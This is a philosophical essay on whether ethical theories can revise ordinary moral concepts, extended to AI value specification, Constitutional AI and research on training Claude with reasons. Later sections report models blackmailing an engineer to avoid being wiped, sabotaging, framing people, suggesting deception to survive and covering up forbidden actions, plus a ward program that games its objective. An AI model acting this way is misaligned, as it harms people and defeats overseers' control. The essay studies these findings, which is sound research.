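Utilitarians also want to correct people's views about justice, and Foot thought they could not do so in the way they supposed. In one example, five patients will die unless a surgeon kills a sixth and makes a serum from his body. Justice forbids the killing, but the utilitarian asks how it can be right to prefer five deaths to one, and this question troubles even people who are sure the surgeon must not do it.

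In "Utilitarianism and the Virtues", a lecture she published in 1983 and expanded in 1985, Foot tried to explain why the question is so troubling. *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues* (Scheffler, 1985) reports that she thought utilitarianism gets its "spellbinding force" from the simple idea that choosing the worse of two states of affairs is always wrong. She responded by asking what it means to call one state of affairs better than another. It is good for leopards that they run fast, and bad for gazelles, but it is not clear what it would mean to say that it is simply good. According to the University of Oxford's *Philippa Foot Obituary*, she challenged consequentialists to explain what it means for a state of affairs to be "good, period". In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), she said that virtues and vices made sense to her but such phrases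 did not.

She thought the phrase was sometimes meaningful. If a rider can rescue either a small group or a large one, a benevolent person will want him to rescue the large one and can sensibly call that the better outcome.

1. In moral contexts, "a good state of affairs" has only the sense that the virtues give it.
2. Benevolence gives it a sense, because a benevolent person aims at the good of others and can compare outcomes by how much good they contain.
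3. Benevolence is one virtue among several, and justice forbids some of the acts by which a person might pursue the good of others.
4. Where justice forbids an act, benevolence is not free to pursue its end, so there is no moral sense in which the outcome containing that act is better.
5. So someone who refuses to act unjustly is not choosing a worse state of affairs.
6. So nobody can overrule justice by pointing out that an unjust act would produce the best state of affairs.

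If Foot is right, a utilitarian who recommends the serum has taken one part of ordinary morality, benevolence, and given it authority over the rest, rather than correcting ordinary morality from outside. He may invent his own sense of "best", but people who have not accepted his theory have no reason to care about it. In her first version, Foot said outright that the phrase has no meaning when applied to an unjust act and its results together. As Scheffler points out, she dropped that sentence from the second version but kept the position behind it.

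The fourth premise is hard to believe. A woman who reads about two shipwrecks can hope that the one with fewer deaths was the one her newspaper reported correctly, without ever having considered a list of virtues. Foot might say that this hope is benevolence, whatever the woman calls it. But wishing other people well is not the same as having the concept of benevolence, let alone believing that justice limits it. If the woman's wish is enough to give "better" a sense, the word keeps that sense when she learns that someone could reduce the deaths only by acting unjustly. Scheffler makes the related point that people who agonise over whether to lie often say the trouble is precisely that lying would have better results, and not all of these people are consequentialists.

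Scheffler also restates the puzzle without mentioning states of affairs. If a gunman will kill five people unless a bystander kills one, the rule against killing will be broken either once or five times. People who accept the rule presumably think it preferable that nobody break it, so it is puzzling that they forbid the bystander to reduce the number of killings. A defender of Foot could say that the rule gives each person only the aim of not killing anyone himself, not the aim of reducing the number of killings. Scheffler replies that it would then be hard to explain why someone should obey the rule when killing would be to his advantage. One possible explanation is that killing is wrong because an unjust character prevents the killer from living a good life. But this leaves out the victim, and Scheffler doubts that Foot herself would say it.

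Scheffler's last complaint is that Foot makes the utilitarian's question too easy to dismiss. If the question were nonsense, or made sense only to people who already accept the theory, it would not trouble those who reject it. He thinks it troubles them because it relies on a familiar idea of rationality: if a person has a goal, and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, then, other things being equal, she should choose that option.

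None of this shows that the surgeon should make the serum. Scheffler allows that rationality may involve more than maximising, and that forbidding such acts may have its own place in it. Someone can hope that fewer patients will die without agreeing that the surgeon may save them by any means. Foot herself wrote that a benevolent person wishes in the abstract for the least possible loss, but does not wish for a killing that reduces the number of killings. Her argument therefore does not show that the utilitarian's comparison is meaningless, but the utilitarian still needs the further premise that the comparison decides what people should do.

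Foot's position also allows more reform than its conclusion suggests. She told Voorhoeve that a right rests on the good that depends on it. Society depends on people not killing one another or taking one another's tools, but nobody has a right not to be annoyed, because being annoyed is not important enough. She added that different standards might apply where people have changed the way they live. On this view, a Victorian husband could not answer Mill just by saying that justice entitled him to his wife's wages, because Mill could ask what good depended on that entitlement. Mill would be correcting what people believe about justice, whereas the surgeon proposes to act against justice whenever doing so would save more lives.

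### Ideals that utilitarians live by

In his half of the book he wrote with Williams, Smart wanted to state a system of ethics "free from traditional and theological associations". Many utilitarians have shared his wish. They tend to admire people who face facts without comforting illusions and who care about strangers as much as about themselves, and to think less of people who are superstitious or selfish.

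Charles Taylor thought this admiration was a difficulty for them. In "The Diversity of Goods", an essay in Sen and Williams's collection, he argued that utilitarians try to do without strong evaluation because they want a single quantity that anyone can calculate. Strong evaluation is the kind that separates caring about one's children from craving a cigarette, and Taylor thought the utilitarians' own ideals of rationality and benevolence depend on it. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), he added that utilitarians are moved by ideals they cannot acknowledge within their theory.

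A doctor gives a third of her salary to people she will never meet, and would be ashamed to stop. A friend offers her a pill that will make her indifferent to strangers and slightly more cheerful, and promises to make her donations himself. Total welfare would be a little higher if she took it. She refuses because she thinks it would make her a worse person. Her theory counts only welfare, so it gives her no reason to refuse unless the pill would do harm later.

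She might reply that her admiration for generosity doesn't count against the theory, because it is useful for people to admire generosity. That is true, but it is not why she admires it. A better reply is that her motives have no bearing on whether utilitarianism is true. A man may take up astronomy to impress his father and still calculate an orbit correctly. Taylor's charge weakens the case for utilitarianism when a utilitarian recommends the theory by appealing to the ideal, for example by telling people that it takes courage and honesty to give up their old prejudices. The ideal is then part of the argument, so the theory should account for it.

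### Keeping concepts because they are useful

Hare's account of moral thinking includes courage, honesty and nearly everything else in ordinary morality, but places them at what he called the intuitive level, which is not where most people would expect them. Maclean explains that Hare distinguished this level from a critical one. At the critical level, a person chooses between acts by working out which would best satisfy everyone's preferences, as Ruth did when she thought about her bonfire. Hare imagined an archangel who always thinks this way because he has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses. At the intuitive level, a person follows firm, fairly simple principles, such as not lying or committing murder, and feels guilty when he breaks them. Hare called someone who can think only at this level a prole.

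Real people have something of both. They rarely have time to calculate, they often get the facts wrong, and they are inclined to cheat in their own favour. So they need principles which their parents have taught them so well that they find the thought of departing from them repugnant. People select these principles through critical thinking. The best set is the one that leads people to act most nearly as they would if they could always think like archangels. When two principles conflict or a case is very unusual, a person may have to think critically, though Hare warned that this is dangerous for humans.

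Hare could therefore say that a theory may correct its background concepts without abolishing them. If critical thinking showed that a rule did more harm than good, as the rule that wives should obey their husbands presumably did, parents should stop teaching it. If it showed that the concept of murder usually prevents terrible acts, they should go on teaching children to regard murder with horror, even though an archangel might approve of a particular murder.

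Williams objected that nobody can hold a disposition wholeheartedly while seeing it as a means to something else. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, he argued that part of being truthful, beyond regularly telling the truth, is seeing a lie as something to avoid because it is a lie. But when a truthful person thinks at Hare's critical level, she has to regard truthfulness as valuable only because it leads people to do useful things. Williams argued that she can't hold both views at once or safely keep them apart, since the same person has to reflect on the theory and tell the truth in everyday life. Earlier utilitarians sometimes avoided the problem by imagining that a few people understood the theory while many others just followed the rules. Williams called this Government House utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors.

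"Nobody" is probably too strong. A recovering alcoholic may know that one glass of champagne at his sister's wedding would do no harm, and that his rule against drinking is a device for all the other occasions. He can still keep the rule without hesitation. It also matters whether someone is explaining a disposition or justifying it. A mother who learns that natural selection favoured parents who loved their children does not love hers any less, because she never thought of evolution as her reason for loving them.

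Loyalty to a friend is harder to treat like the rule against champagne. If Tom discovers that Peter reviews their friendship every January to check that loyalty still produces good results, Tom may reasonably feel that Peter is less of a friend than he thought, even if Peter has always decided to continue. Hare would say that Peter should review only the general practice of loyalty, and only seldom. This helps, but Peter still believes that Tom has no claim on him beyond what the practice achieves. People do need to reflect on their loyalties, since some loyalties, such as those to gangs, are misplaced. But they usually do so by asking whether the person or group deserves their loyalty, and they can conclude that a friend does.

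So a utilitarian can probably keep most ordinary rules in the way Hare describes, but some of the concepts will change. Maclean's example is a ship's captain who refuses to let his starving, shipwrecked crew kill and eat one of the crew, because it would be murder. Hare would have to say that the captain is an admirable man who does not realise he is thinking only at the intuitive level. Maclean asks why we should think the captain is ignorant rather than Hare. Hare's answer depends on his derivation of critical thinking from the logic of "ought", which Nagel and Williams had good reasons to reject. Without that derivation, the captain can say that he knows what murder is, and that Hare has described a different and weaker concept.

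### Two warnings about reform

The philosopher Stuart Hampshire feared that utilitarians would wear away the customs on which respect for human life depends. He was the critic who called utilitarianism an obstruction in The New York Review of Books in January 1973. He thought it had been a bold and even subversive doctrine until about 1939, with a record of successful social criticism. But by 1973 governments had much greater powers, and experts could calculate more of the remote effects of using them. An adviser might weigh the deaths of one group of people against a gain in amenity for future generations. Hampshire thought politicians had used calculations of this kind to coolly justify persecutions, massacres and wars.

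A utilitarian will reply that those calculations were wrong. Hampshire said so too, and a war that kills thousands for benefits that never arrive is a disaster by the principle of utility. The remedy might be better calculation, or a firm rule of Hare's kind that forbids officials to bargain with lives.

But Hampshire had another argument, which does not depend on bad arithmetic. He thought that the prohibition on killing belongs with many other habits, including ceremonies for the dead, gentleness towards the senile, the treatment of convicts and ordinary good manners. These habits already express moral beliefs, and what people say about rights and duties develops and corrects them. If reformers come to regard the habits only as a means of producing desirable states of mind, the moral statements that remain are "thin and uninteresting". He wrote that to a strict utilitarian, the horror of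 killing is only the horror of causing other losses, chiefly of possible happiness, and is superstition where there are no such losses. People who believed this, and did not replace the old barriers with new ones, would have no particular reason to protect human life.

Hampshire thought people could reflect on the prohibition, recognise that human beings invented it, and even understand its social function, yet still reaffirm it because it belongs to a way of life they admire. He suggested that one reason for accepting a way of life is that it has long seemed natural and on the whole still does.

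In 1869 this reason would seem to have supported the subordination of women, which had seemed natural for a very long time. That was Mill's complaint. Hampshire allowed that there might be reasons on the other side, but the most obvious one is the harm that a custom does to people, which utilitarians have always pointed out. The Gifford lecture *Two Secular Critics of Humanist Ethics* puts a related question to Hampshire, asking on what basis people are to choose a way of life together. They cannot simply choose one each, because ways of life include arrangements for property, justice and sexual conduct.

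Hampshire's prediction is also doubtful. Since 1973 many countries have abolished the death penalty while their funeral customs, manners and sexual rules changed a good deal. This suggests that respect for life can survive the loss of many old observances, though it does not refute him, because the reformers often spoke of human dignity rather than total welfare.

Maclean's warning is about concepts rather than customs. She discusses a proposal by the philosopher John Harris in which two patients will die unless Y gets a new heart and Z gets new lungs. Doctors could save both by killing A, who is healthy, so that one person dies instead of two. The doctors answer that this would be murder. In Maclean's account, Harris replies that because they value individual lives, they should replace their concept of murder, which leads to more deaths, with one that does not apply to killings of this kind.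 As she describes the change, the doctors think killing A is wrong because it is murder, whereas the reformer counts a killing as murder only because it is wrong, which he decides on other grounds.

She thinks that if a moral concept can limit the pursuit of utility, utilitarians must either redefine it so that it no longer does or stop using it. Because utility, understood as the satisfaction of preferences, is not itself a moral concept, she concludes that a pure utilitarian would end up with no morality.

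Maclean illustrates this with a chapel that has to choose between a seaside outing and a tea party for its Sunday school. The deacons might reasonably do what most of the children prefer. Although this resembles utilitarian reasoning, she points out that they let the majority decide because it is fair, and fairness is a moral concept. If one deacon believes that seaside outings encourage lewdness, counting preferences will not settle whether he is right, even though it decides where the children go.

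The example works well against Hare, who said that critical thinking uses only facts and the logic of moral words. It works less well against Bentham. "It would hurt the horse" is a moral reason if anything is, and Maclean agrees that people rightly consider how their acts affect others' well-being, though she thinks other things count too. Her doctors may therefore be right about A, but having a word for the act doesn't settle the matter. A Victorian judge could call a wife's leaving her husband "desertion", and that was not always a fair description of what she had done.

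### Whether the more general belief should win

In "Why Practice Needs Ethical Theory" (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum defended ethical theory against critics such as Williams. She argued mainly that people would still rely on theory if philosophers stopped producing it, because ordinary judgments already contain pieces of economics, religious doctrine and old opinions about what women are for. With an explicit ethical theory, people can at least examine the reasons and check whether they are consistent.

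This is a good answer to anyone who trusts what has long felt natural. But it defends theory in general, and Nussbaum has persistently criticised utilitarianism, partly because women who have never had enough food or schooling may learn to be content with less. Her own theory lists ten central capabilities that a decent society should secure for everyone, such as bodily health and the ability to take part in politics. A theory can therefore criticise custom without reducing everything to one principle.

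Many philosophers nevertheless feel that one principle would be better than ten. In *Generality and Moral Justification*, Loeb (1996) argues that demands for generality push them to rank consequentialism above views that include specific limits on what people may do. He says that few philosophers explicitly accept these demands and that nobody has stated them very clearly. In his dissertation, *Generality in Moral Reflection* (1991), he tried to find out what underlies them.

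Loeb first distinguished generality from universality and consistency. "Nobody should read another person's letters" applies to everybody, and a person can follow it consistently, but it covers only letters. He then considered why someone might trust it less than a principle covering all conduct. One possible reason is that specific convictions have disreputable origins or favour the people who hold them. Loeb rejected this as a general argument. Very general principles can also favour the people who hold them, as when a factory owner finds it convenient to believe that only total output matters.

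A more common suggestion is that specific beliefs need a kind of support that general ones do not. Foundationalists think that justification ends in beliefs that need no further support, and Loeb argues that some of them are committed to thinking that these beliefs must be very general. Coherentists think that beliefs support one another by fitting together, and some of them prefer the simplest set, which in practice means the most general. Loeb thinks both views assume that a specific moral claim can be true only if some further reason makes it true, and he disputes this. It isn't obvious that the wrongness of torturing a child for fun must follow from a broader truth, or that the broader truth would be more certain.

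Loeb also thought that philosophers overrate the practical usefulness of very general principles, and that where such principles are useful, people must weigh that usefulness against their moral concerns. He wanted neither general nor specific convictions to take precedence by default, but he did not conclude that generality is unimportant.

This fits the history of reform. Bentham defeated his opponents partly because they believed that a horse's pain did not matter and, when he asked why, could give no reason relevant to pain. The greater generality of his principle was not enough by itself. The doctors who refuse to kill A can give a relevant reason, which is that A has done nothing to lose his claim on his own heart. A utilitarian may think this reason too weak, but he has to show that it is.

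### A test for revisions

A revision undermines itself if it removes a concept that its own justification still uses. It can fail in at least this way whether or not general beliefs are better than specific ones.

A headmistress might propose dropping the concept of fairness from the school rules because quarrels about it take up time and make the children less happy on the whole. A teacher then asks why the quiet children's happiness should count as much as the noisy children's. If the headmistress replies that anything else would be unfair, she still needs the concept she wants to remove. She could keep fairness but restrict it to important matters, or find another reason for counting the children equally, such as Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence.

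The test applies only to what supports the revision. A concept that helped people discover a theory may no longer be needed once they have better reasons for the theory, as a child can stop using pebbles when she has learned to prove her sums. People may also use a concept to show what is wrong with it. A sceptic who says that a real witch would hardly let a village constable arrest her is not assuming that witches exist.

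Bentham's revision passes because he removed the belief that animals do not count for a reason that does not depend on that belief, namely that animals suffer. Mill's passes too, because he rejected the idea of natural subordination but kept justice, freedom and welfare. A utilitarian who recommends the serum because fewer people will die may also pass, if he can explain without using the concept of justice why each patient counts equally.

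Other revisions do worse. If the doctor with the salary says that people should be impartial because impartiality is admirable, but on her theory only what is useful is admirable, she is in the headmistress's position. Harris tells the doctors to give up their concept of murder because they value each individual life. But according to Maclean, part of what they mean by valuing a person's life is that they will not kill him for his organs, so if Harris uses their idea of the value of life, his justification contains what he wants to remove. He could use his own idea instead, and the revision would pass the test, but he would not have shown that the doctors are inconsistent, and he would have to persuade them to value lives in his way.

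A revision can pass the test and still be wrong. A general might remove the concept of mercy from his orders and argue only that this will win the war sooner. His argument does not use the concept of mercy, so the revision passes the test, but his orders may still be atrocious.

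## Specifying values for decision-making systems

The general who leaves mercy out of his orders still knows what mercy is, and so do his soldiers, but a computer program may have no such knowledge. People who build decision-making systems therefore face the problem of value specification, which is how to state what a system should pursue or respect, whether by a formula, examples or written principles.

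How hard it is to specify values depends on the system. Some programs receive a formula and have no concepts beyond the quantities in it. By contrast, developers train a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to predict enormous amounts of human writing before they give it any principle. That writing is full of promises, insults, cruelty and remorse.

### A formula for a hospital ward

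Suppose a hospital installs a program to run a ward of twenty elderly patients. The program sets the physiotherapy timetable, controls the bed rails and directs the nurses. The managers tell it to minimise falls. According to past records, there will be about six falls next month if patients walk around as usual, and none if they stay in bed. So the program cancels physiotherapy, raises every rail and sends the nurses round with bedpans. Nobody falls, but by the end of the month several patients who walked into the hospital can no longer stand.

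A nurse with the same instruction would not have done this. She knows that falls matter because they hurt people, that patients hope to go home, and that keeping an adult in bed against her will is serious even if it is safe. The managers never told her this, because she learned it long before she became a nurse.

The managers could add a penalty for each day a patient spends in bed. The program might then put the patients in chairs that they cannot get out of. If the managers forbid that too, it might discharge the frailest patients, whose falls at home aren't counted. The managers may eventually find a formula that is good enough for this ward, but only because they can recognise each result as imprisonment or neglect, while the program just gets another number each time.

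"Minimise falls" has enough content for the program to carry it out exactly, so it is not fatuous in that sense. But the program contains nothing about why falls should be minimised. The principle of utility has a better claim to include that reason. By that principle, what happened on the ward was wrong, because a month in bed made the patients' lives worse. A utilitarian might therefore advise the managers to have the program maximise welfare instead of minimising falls. But the program needs a figure for welfare, so it has the same problem as Nora with her meter. If the figure is based on how much pain patients report, the program may get the best score by sedating them.

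### Inferring what people want

Programmers can also have the program infer the formula by observing people. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which gives a number for each outcome, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, it observes someone's behaviour and estimates which reward function would explain it. On the ward, Mrs Ellis never walks to the day room because she thinks patients need permission to leave their beds, but the program concludes that she doesn't like it there.

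*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gave an early formal statement of this problem. In its example, Alice wants coffee. She much prefers a family bakery to a fast-food franchise, but the bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and she doesn't realise the building is unlocked. She goes to the franchise. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the franchise.

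The standard method uses Bayes's rule,

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ)

where R is a possible reward function and ζ is the path the person took. To work out how likely the path is, the observer assumes that the person planned it with an accurate picture of the surroundings. Rane and colleagues drop this assumption. They add a term T̃ for the person's own, possibly simplified, picture, which they call a construal:

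P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

The observer now estimates what the person wants and how she sees the situation at the same time.

Invented figures show how much this can matter. Alice goes out for coffee on three days. On two of them, the bakery is in the closed courtyard and she goes to the franchise. On the third, the bakery has a stall in the street and she goes there. Suppose people act on their tastes and beliefs 95 per cent of the time, and the observer starts with no opinion about Alice's tastes. If he assumes that she knows the building is unlocked, he will be 95 per cent sure that she prefers the franchise. If he instead thinks there is an even chance that she believes it is locked, he will be about 90 per cent sure that she prefers the bakery.

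Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse a program can do in the real task if it ignores construals. The limit is

γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × D

where |R|max is the size of the largest reward, D measures how far the person's picture differs from reality, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. When γ is 0.9, the part of the formula that contains it comes to 90, and when γ is 0.99 it comes to 9,900. So the error can be enormous in tasks where the distant future matters, although a limit doesn't show how large the error usually is.

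To see whether this happens in practice, they simulated people walking through three mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow one. Some obstacles had notches, pale squares that a person could walk through but might not notice. One simulated walker preferred the pink goal but did not understand notches, so he reached it in only one of the three mazes. The standard program assigned a high probability to his preferring yellow, while the program that also estimated construals correctly inferred that he preferred pink.

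They then gave the same task to 100 people. In three of the four scenarios, 98 or 99 per cent correctly inferred which goal the walker preferred. In the hard one, where the walker wanted the pink goal and did not understand notches, 70 per cent did. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the new program's and 0.76 with the standard program's, though across only four scenarios. The instructions had told people that walkers might overlook the notches and think a goal was out of reach. The experiment therefore shows that people can allow for another person's construal, but is weaker evidence that they do so without a reminder.

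Alice has every concept she needs and has merely missed a fact about a door, but the same formula also covers someone who has no concept of a cycle lane and stands in one. A more serious limit is that the program could consider that a walker had overlooked the notches only because the programmers had put this possibility on its list. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless more features. To guess that Mrs Ellis is waiting for permission, the program on the ward would need something like the concept of permission. The method removes background concepts from the formula, but programmers still need them to draw up the list of construals.

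In a later paper, *Concept Alignment*, Rane argued more generally that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. Other researchers have since questioned whether preferences are the right thing to infer.

### Preferences and thick models of value

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues argued that preferences leave out the thick content of human values, and that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, rather than rely on preferences. Zhi-Xuan also contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment*, a December 2025 proposal by Edelman and many others.

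Edelman and colleagues first object that preferences mix values with everything else that affects people's choices. Someone who scrolls through social media until two in the morning may be enjoying her friends' company or unable to stop, and the record of her choices is the same either way. Economists have tried to exclude choices made when people are addicted or badly informed. But Edelman and colleagues point out that somebody then has to decide what counts as well informed, and preferences do not settle that. Harsanyi had the same difficulty when he excluded sadistic and envious preferences.

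Preferences also leave out reasons. Mr Hall and Mrs Ellis both prefer staying in bed to going for a walk, but he is afraid of falling again and she doesn't want to bother the nurses. Their rankings are the same, yet a good nurse would reassure him and offer her an arm. Likewise, when a society turns against slavery, its preferences change, but the rankings alone do not show whether it learned something or merely changed its mind.

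A third complaint concerns customs. People applaud a performance or bow to a guest because that is how their society shows appreciation or respect. A model that contains only preferences can represent the bow only as something a person enjoys or as a means to something else.

None of this refutes utilitarianism. A hedonist does not measure welfare by preferences, and a utilitarian who does can reply that she means the preferences people would have if they understood their situation. But a machine needs data to apply her principle, and the data she can most easily collect are people's choices.

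Designers could instead write values down in ordinary language. Edelman and colleagues object to this too, if the text doesn't explain what values are or how they are related. Suppose a system is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give him the answers, refuse so that he learns something, or explain the ideas without the answers. The word "helpful" does not determine which of these it should do. Researchers who ask the public for principles may also get slogans, or requests such as that the AI should be fun.

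They propose "thick models of value" instead. The name comes partly from thick concepts, but it covers any structured way of representing values that restricts what can count as a value. A designer might accept as values only what people consider part of living well, and exclude mere means such as money. She might require a norm to have a place in a real practice, or a value to have proved beneficial from several points of view. Or she might accept a new value only if it corrects an error in an old one, much as Taylor thought people could recognise progress in a change of view.

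Klingefjord and colleagues developed a method that uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases. In one case, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks ChatGPT for advice. The interview asks people what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, and they may answer that they would try to be kind or supportive. Asking for preferences instead would probably produce a dispute about which choice to recommend, and asking for principles might produce "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

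This is a promising way to find agreement, but some of that agreement may come from leaving out what people disagree about. Edelman and colleagues list "follow Biblical teachings" among the ideological statements that an interviewer should look past to find the values underneath. The Catholic housewife who argued with the rationalist about birth control would not accept that obedience to God is a slogan for kindness. If the designer's account of values excludes her reason, the designer has taken a side. Edelman and colleagues say their approach does not impose one view of how to live, and describe it as still mostly theoretical.

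### One principle for a language model

Their complaint about written principles is strongest when the words alone must specify the values, which may not be the case in a language model. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested how much one general principle could achieve.

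At the time, companies usually trained chatbots with human feedback. People compared pairs of answers, and the training made the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. In Constitutional AI, a language model compares the answers instead, using written principles. The procedure has five steps.

1. Researchers collect questions that might reveal a worrying trait, such as a desire for power.
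2. A model writes two answers to each question.
3. A second model reads a principle and estimates which answer fits it better.
4. The researchers use these comparisons to train a third model, called a preference model, which gives any answer a score.
5. They train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

Kundu and colleagues first wrote four specific principles for each of five traits an AI might show: stating a desire for power, for self-preservation, or for self-replication, tending to take risks, and insisting that it has its own identity. They then replaced all these principles with one that amounted to "do what's best for humanity".

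The general principle did nearly as well as the specific ones on several of the traits. It was weakest on identity, where the preference model chose the harmless answer nearly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model did surprisingly well on ordinary harmful remarks, which its training had not covered. On 500 pairs of answers where four people had agreed which was less harmful, it picked that answer more often than a preference model that had learned about harm from human feedback.

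The finished chatbots also differed, for example when asked what they would do if people might take away something essential to their survival. A model trained only to be helpful suggested secrecy, force and deception. The model trained with both the general principle and helpfulness data answered that it would not deceive or harm anyone merely to survive. A version trained without the helpfulness data became evasive as training went on.

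The single principle was a set of nine sentences, from which the researchers drew at random. One is about which answer a person who deeply loves humanity would prefer, which sounds like Hursthouse's virtue ethics. Another is about avoiding any harm. A third refers to someone who cares only about promoting human welfare, which is close to utilitarianism. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) later turned the nine into commands for robots and compared other rules with them. Someone applying the nine without help would find that they sometimes conflict.

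The principles also don't mention poisons, insults or fraud, yet the preference model could identify which answers were harmful. Some of the information it needed may have come from a few worked examples that the comparing model was given with each principle, but most of it presumably came from the writing on which the models had trained. *Virtues, Rights, or Consequences?* (Queloz, 2024) makes a similar point about people. Someone who had only the concept of moral duty could not tell when she had a duty, because recognising the situations in which duties arise requires other concepts, such as promise and need.

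The effect of model size does not provide further support. The general principle worked well for the traits only when the preference model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and not when it had 52 billion or fewer. But the model that applied the principle to make the comparisons always had 175 billion parameters. The smaller preference models had trouble learning from those comparisons, which does not show that a smaller model would have misunderstood the principle.

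Kundu and colleagues saw a potentially huge problem in letting the model interpret "good for humanity", because they expected its interpretation to vary with culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model may favour whichever perspectives its training text represents best, and that people may not notice this until the system is in use. If most of the text came from Wogeo, the model might count only people in the same district as "humanity". Kundu and colleagues found that specific principles gave them finer control over particular harms, and concluded that both general and specific principles have value.

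### Teaching reasons as well as conduct

Anthropic has since moved towards much longer documents. The constitution for Claude that it published in 2026 uses words such as "good", "wise" and "ethical" in their ordinary senses, rather than starting from a definition of the good or a single principle, and it gives reasons for much of its guidance. Anthropic therefore relies openly on background concepts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the separate question of whether a model that has learned such a document behaves accordingly.

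In 2025 researchers found that language models from several companies sometimes did outrageous things in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with the goal of serving American interests reads emails revealing that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models used the affair to blackmail him.

Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of preventing this in Claude Sonnet 4. They first used about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in similar dilemmas, which hardly helped. Examples in which the model also explains why it is behaving well worked much better. In the most efficient set, called "difficult advice", the model gives thoughtful advice to a user who could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or avoiding supervision. The model faces no dilemma itself. The table shows how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, involving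 blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice to users | 3 million | about 1% or less |

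The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing it, a model checked each answer against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate rose to 19 per cent.

In another experiment they trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving admirably. None of the stories was about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The researchers worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it, but models that remembered it better also tended to answer open questions in its spirit and to blackmail less. Even so, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

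Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show how much the background affects what a model learns from an example. They trained two copies of a small model on different sets of documents. One set explained a liking for certain cheeses by the value of affordable things, and the other explained it by loyalty to America. They then trained both copies on the same statements of preference, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The first copy went on to favour cheaper art and transport, and the second to endorse more pro-American political opinions.

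They also compared three documents containing the same five rules: one with only the rules, one with reasons for them, and one with more detailed rules added to match the length of the second. Some models that had learned only the rules reinterpreted them to justify doing harm. In one of the two models they tested, this happened in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with the detailed rules and 2 per cent with the reasons. Midgley might have expected reasons to help, since she thought people do not understand why a rule binds them until they see the reasons for the practice. But adding detailed rules also helped, even without reasons.

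These results come from particular tests, and other evidence from the same company is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions real incidents, including AI systems attacking other people's computers and trying to cover up forbidden actions. OpenAI similarly warns that models that seem aligned in testing may not be aligned in use.

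The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test results without improving a separate audit. They claim only that some kinds of training carry over better than others, and add that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations. In an earlier experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour did not reflect robust values.

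### What success with a principle supports

A defender of utilitarianism could find some support in the 2023 experiment. A very general principle guided conduct in cases it never mentioned, so it was not fatuous. It worked because the model already had, in some form, the concepts that the ward program lacked. This supports the background reply, at least about application. A theory does not have to include the background concepts if whoever applies it already has them.

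The result does not support the claim that the principle is justified. The researchers counted an answer as harmless when people judged it harmless, so the general principle succeeded by agreeing with ordinary judgment. This agreement was to be expected, because the model had learned what "good" means from the writing of people much like the judges. A utilitarian cannot treat it as independent evidence for the principle, just as the health board could not use its total of 800 to show that relatives should count.

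The cheese experiment shows the same thing more simply. The method successfully taught one model to value cheap things and another to value American things. At most one set of documents could have been right about why people should prefer cream cheese. A wicked principle might also work well in a model trained on enough text about it.

The experiments also show that a background can mislead. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude blackmailed people largely because its safety training had not covered such situations, so it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction in which AI systems turn on their makers. Anthropic has suggested more generally that these models behave in human-like ways by default. If so, they learn from examples of jealousy and revenge in the same writing that gives them the concept of loyalty. A developer who relies on the background still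 has to decide which parts of it to correct, as Bentham and Mill did.

### Using moral words and grasping their point

Critics may deny that a language model has moral concepts at all. They may say that learning which words people use after which other words is not the same as seeing why cruelty matters. A child learns the word "pain" partly by being hurt and comforted, and a language model does not learn it that way.

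McDowell's argument about the outsider who cannot predict the use of "chaste" is relevant to this objection. He holds that nobody can extend a thick word to new cases without grasping its point, so a model that extends "cruel" correctly either grasps its point or is a counterexample. A critic would probably call the model a counterexample. He could say that McDowell was thinking of an outsider with a neutral description of past cases, whereas the model was trained on millions of discussions in which insiders explain what they object to and why.

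The blackmail case suggests a different answer. Before the extra training, models that blackmailed Kyle often wrote that using the affair could be considered blackmail, called it an ethical grey area, and did it anyway. Like the bully who knows exactly which remark is cruel and makes it, they had the right concept for describing the act, but it did not stop them. The distinction between what a principle needs in order to be applied and what it needs in order to motivate anyone therefore matters in practice, because developers may provide the first without the second.

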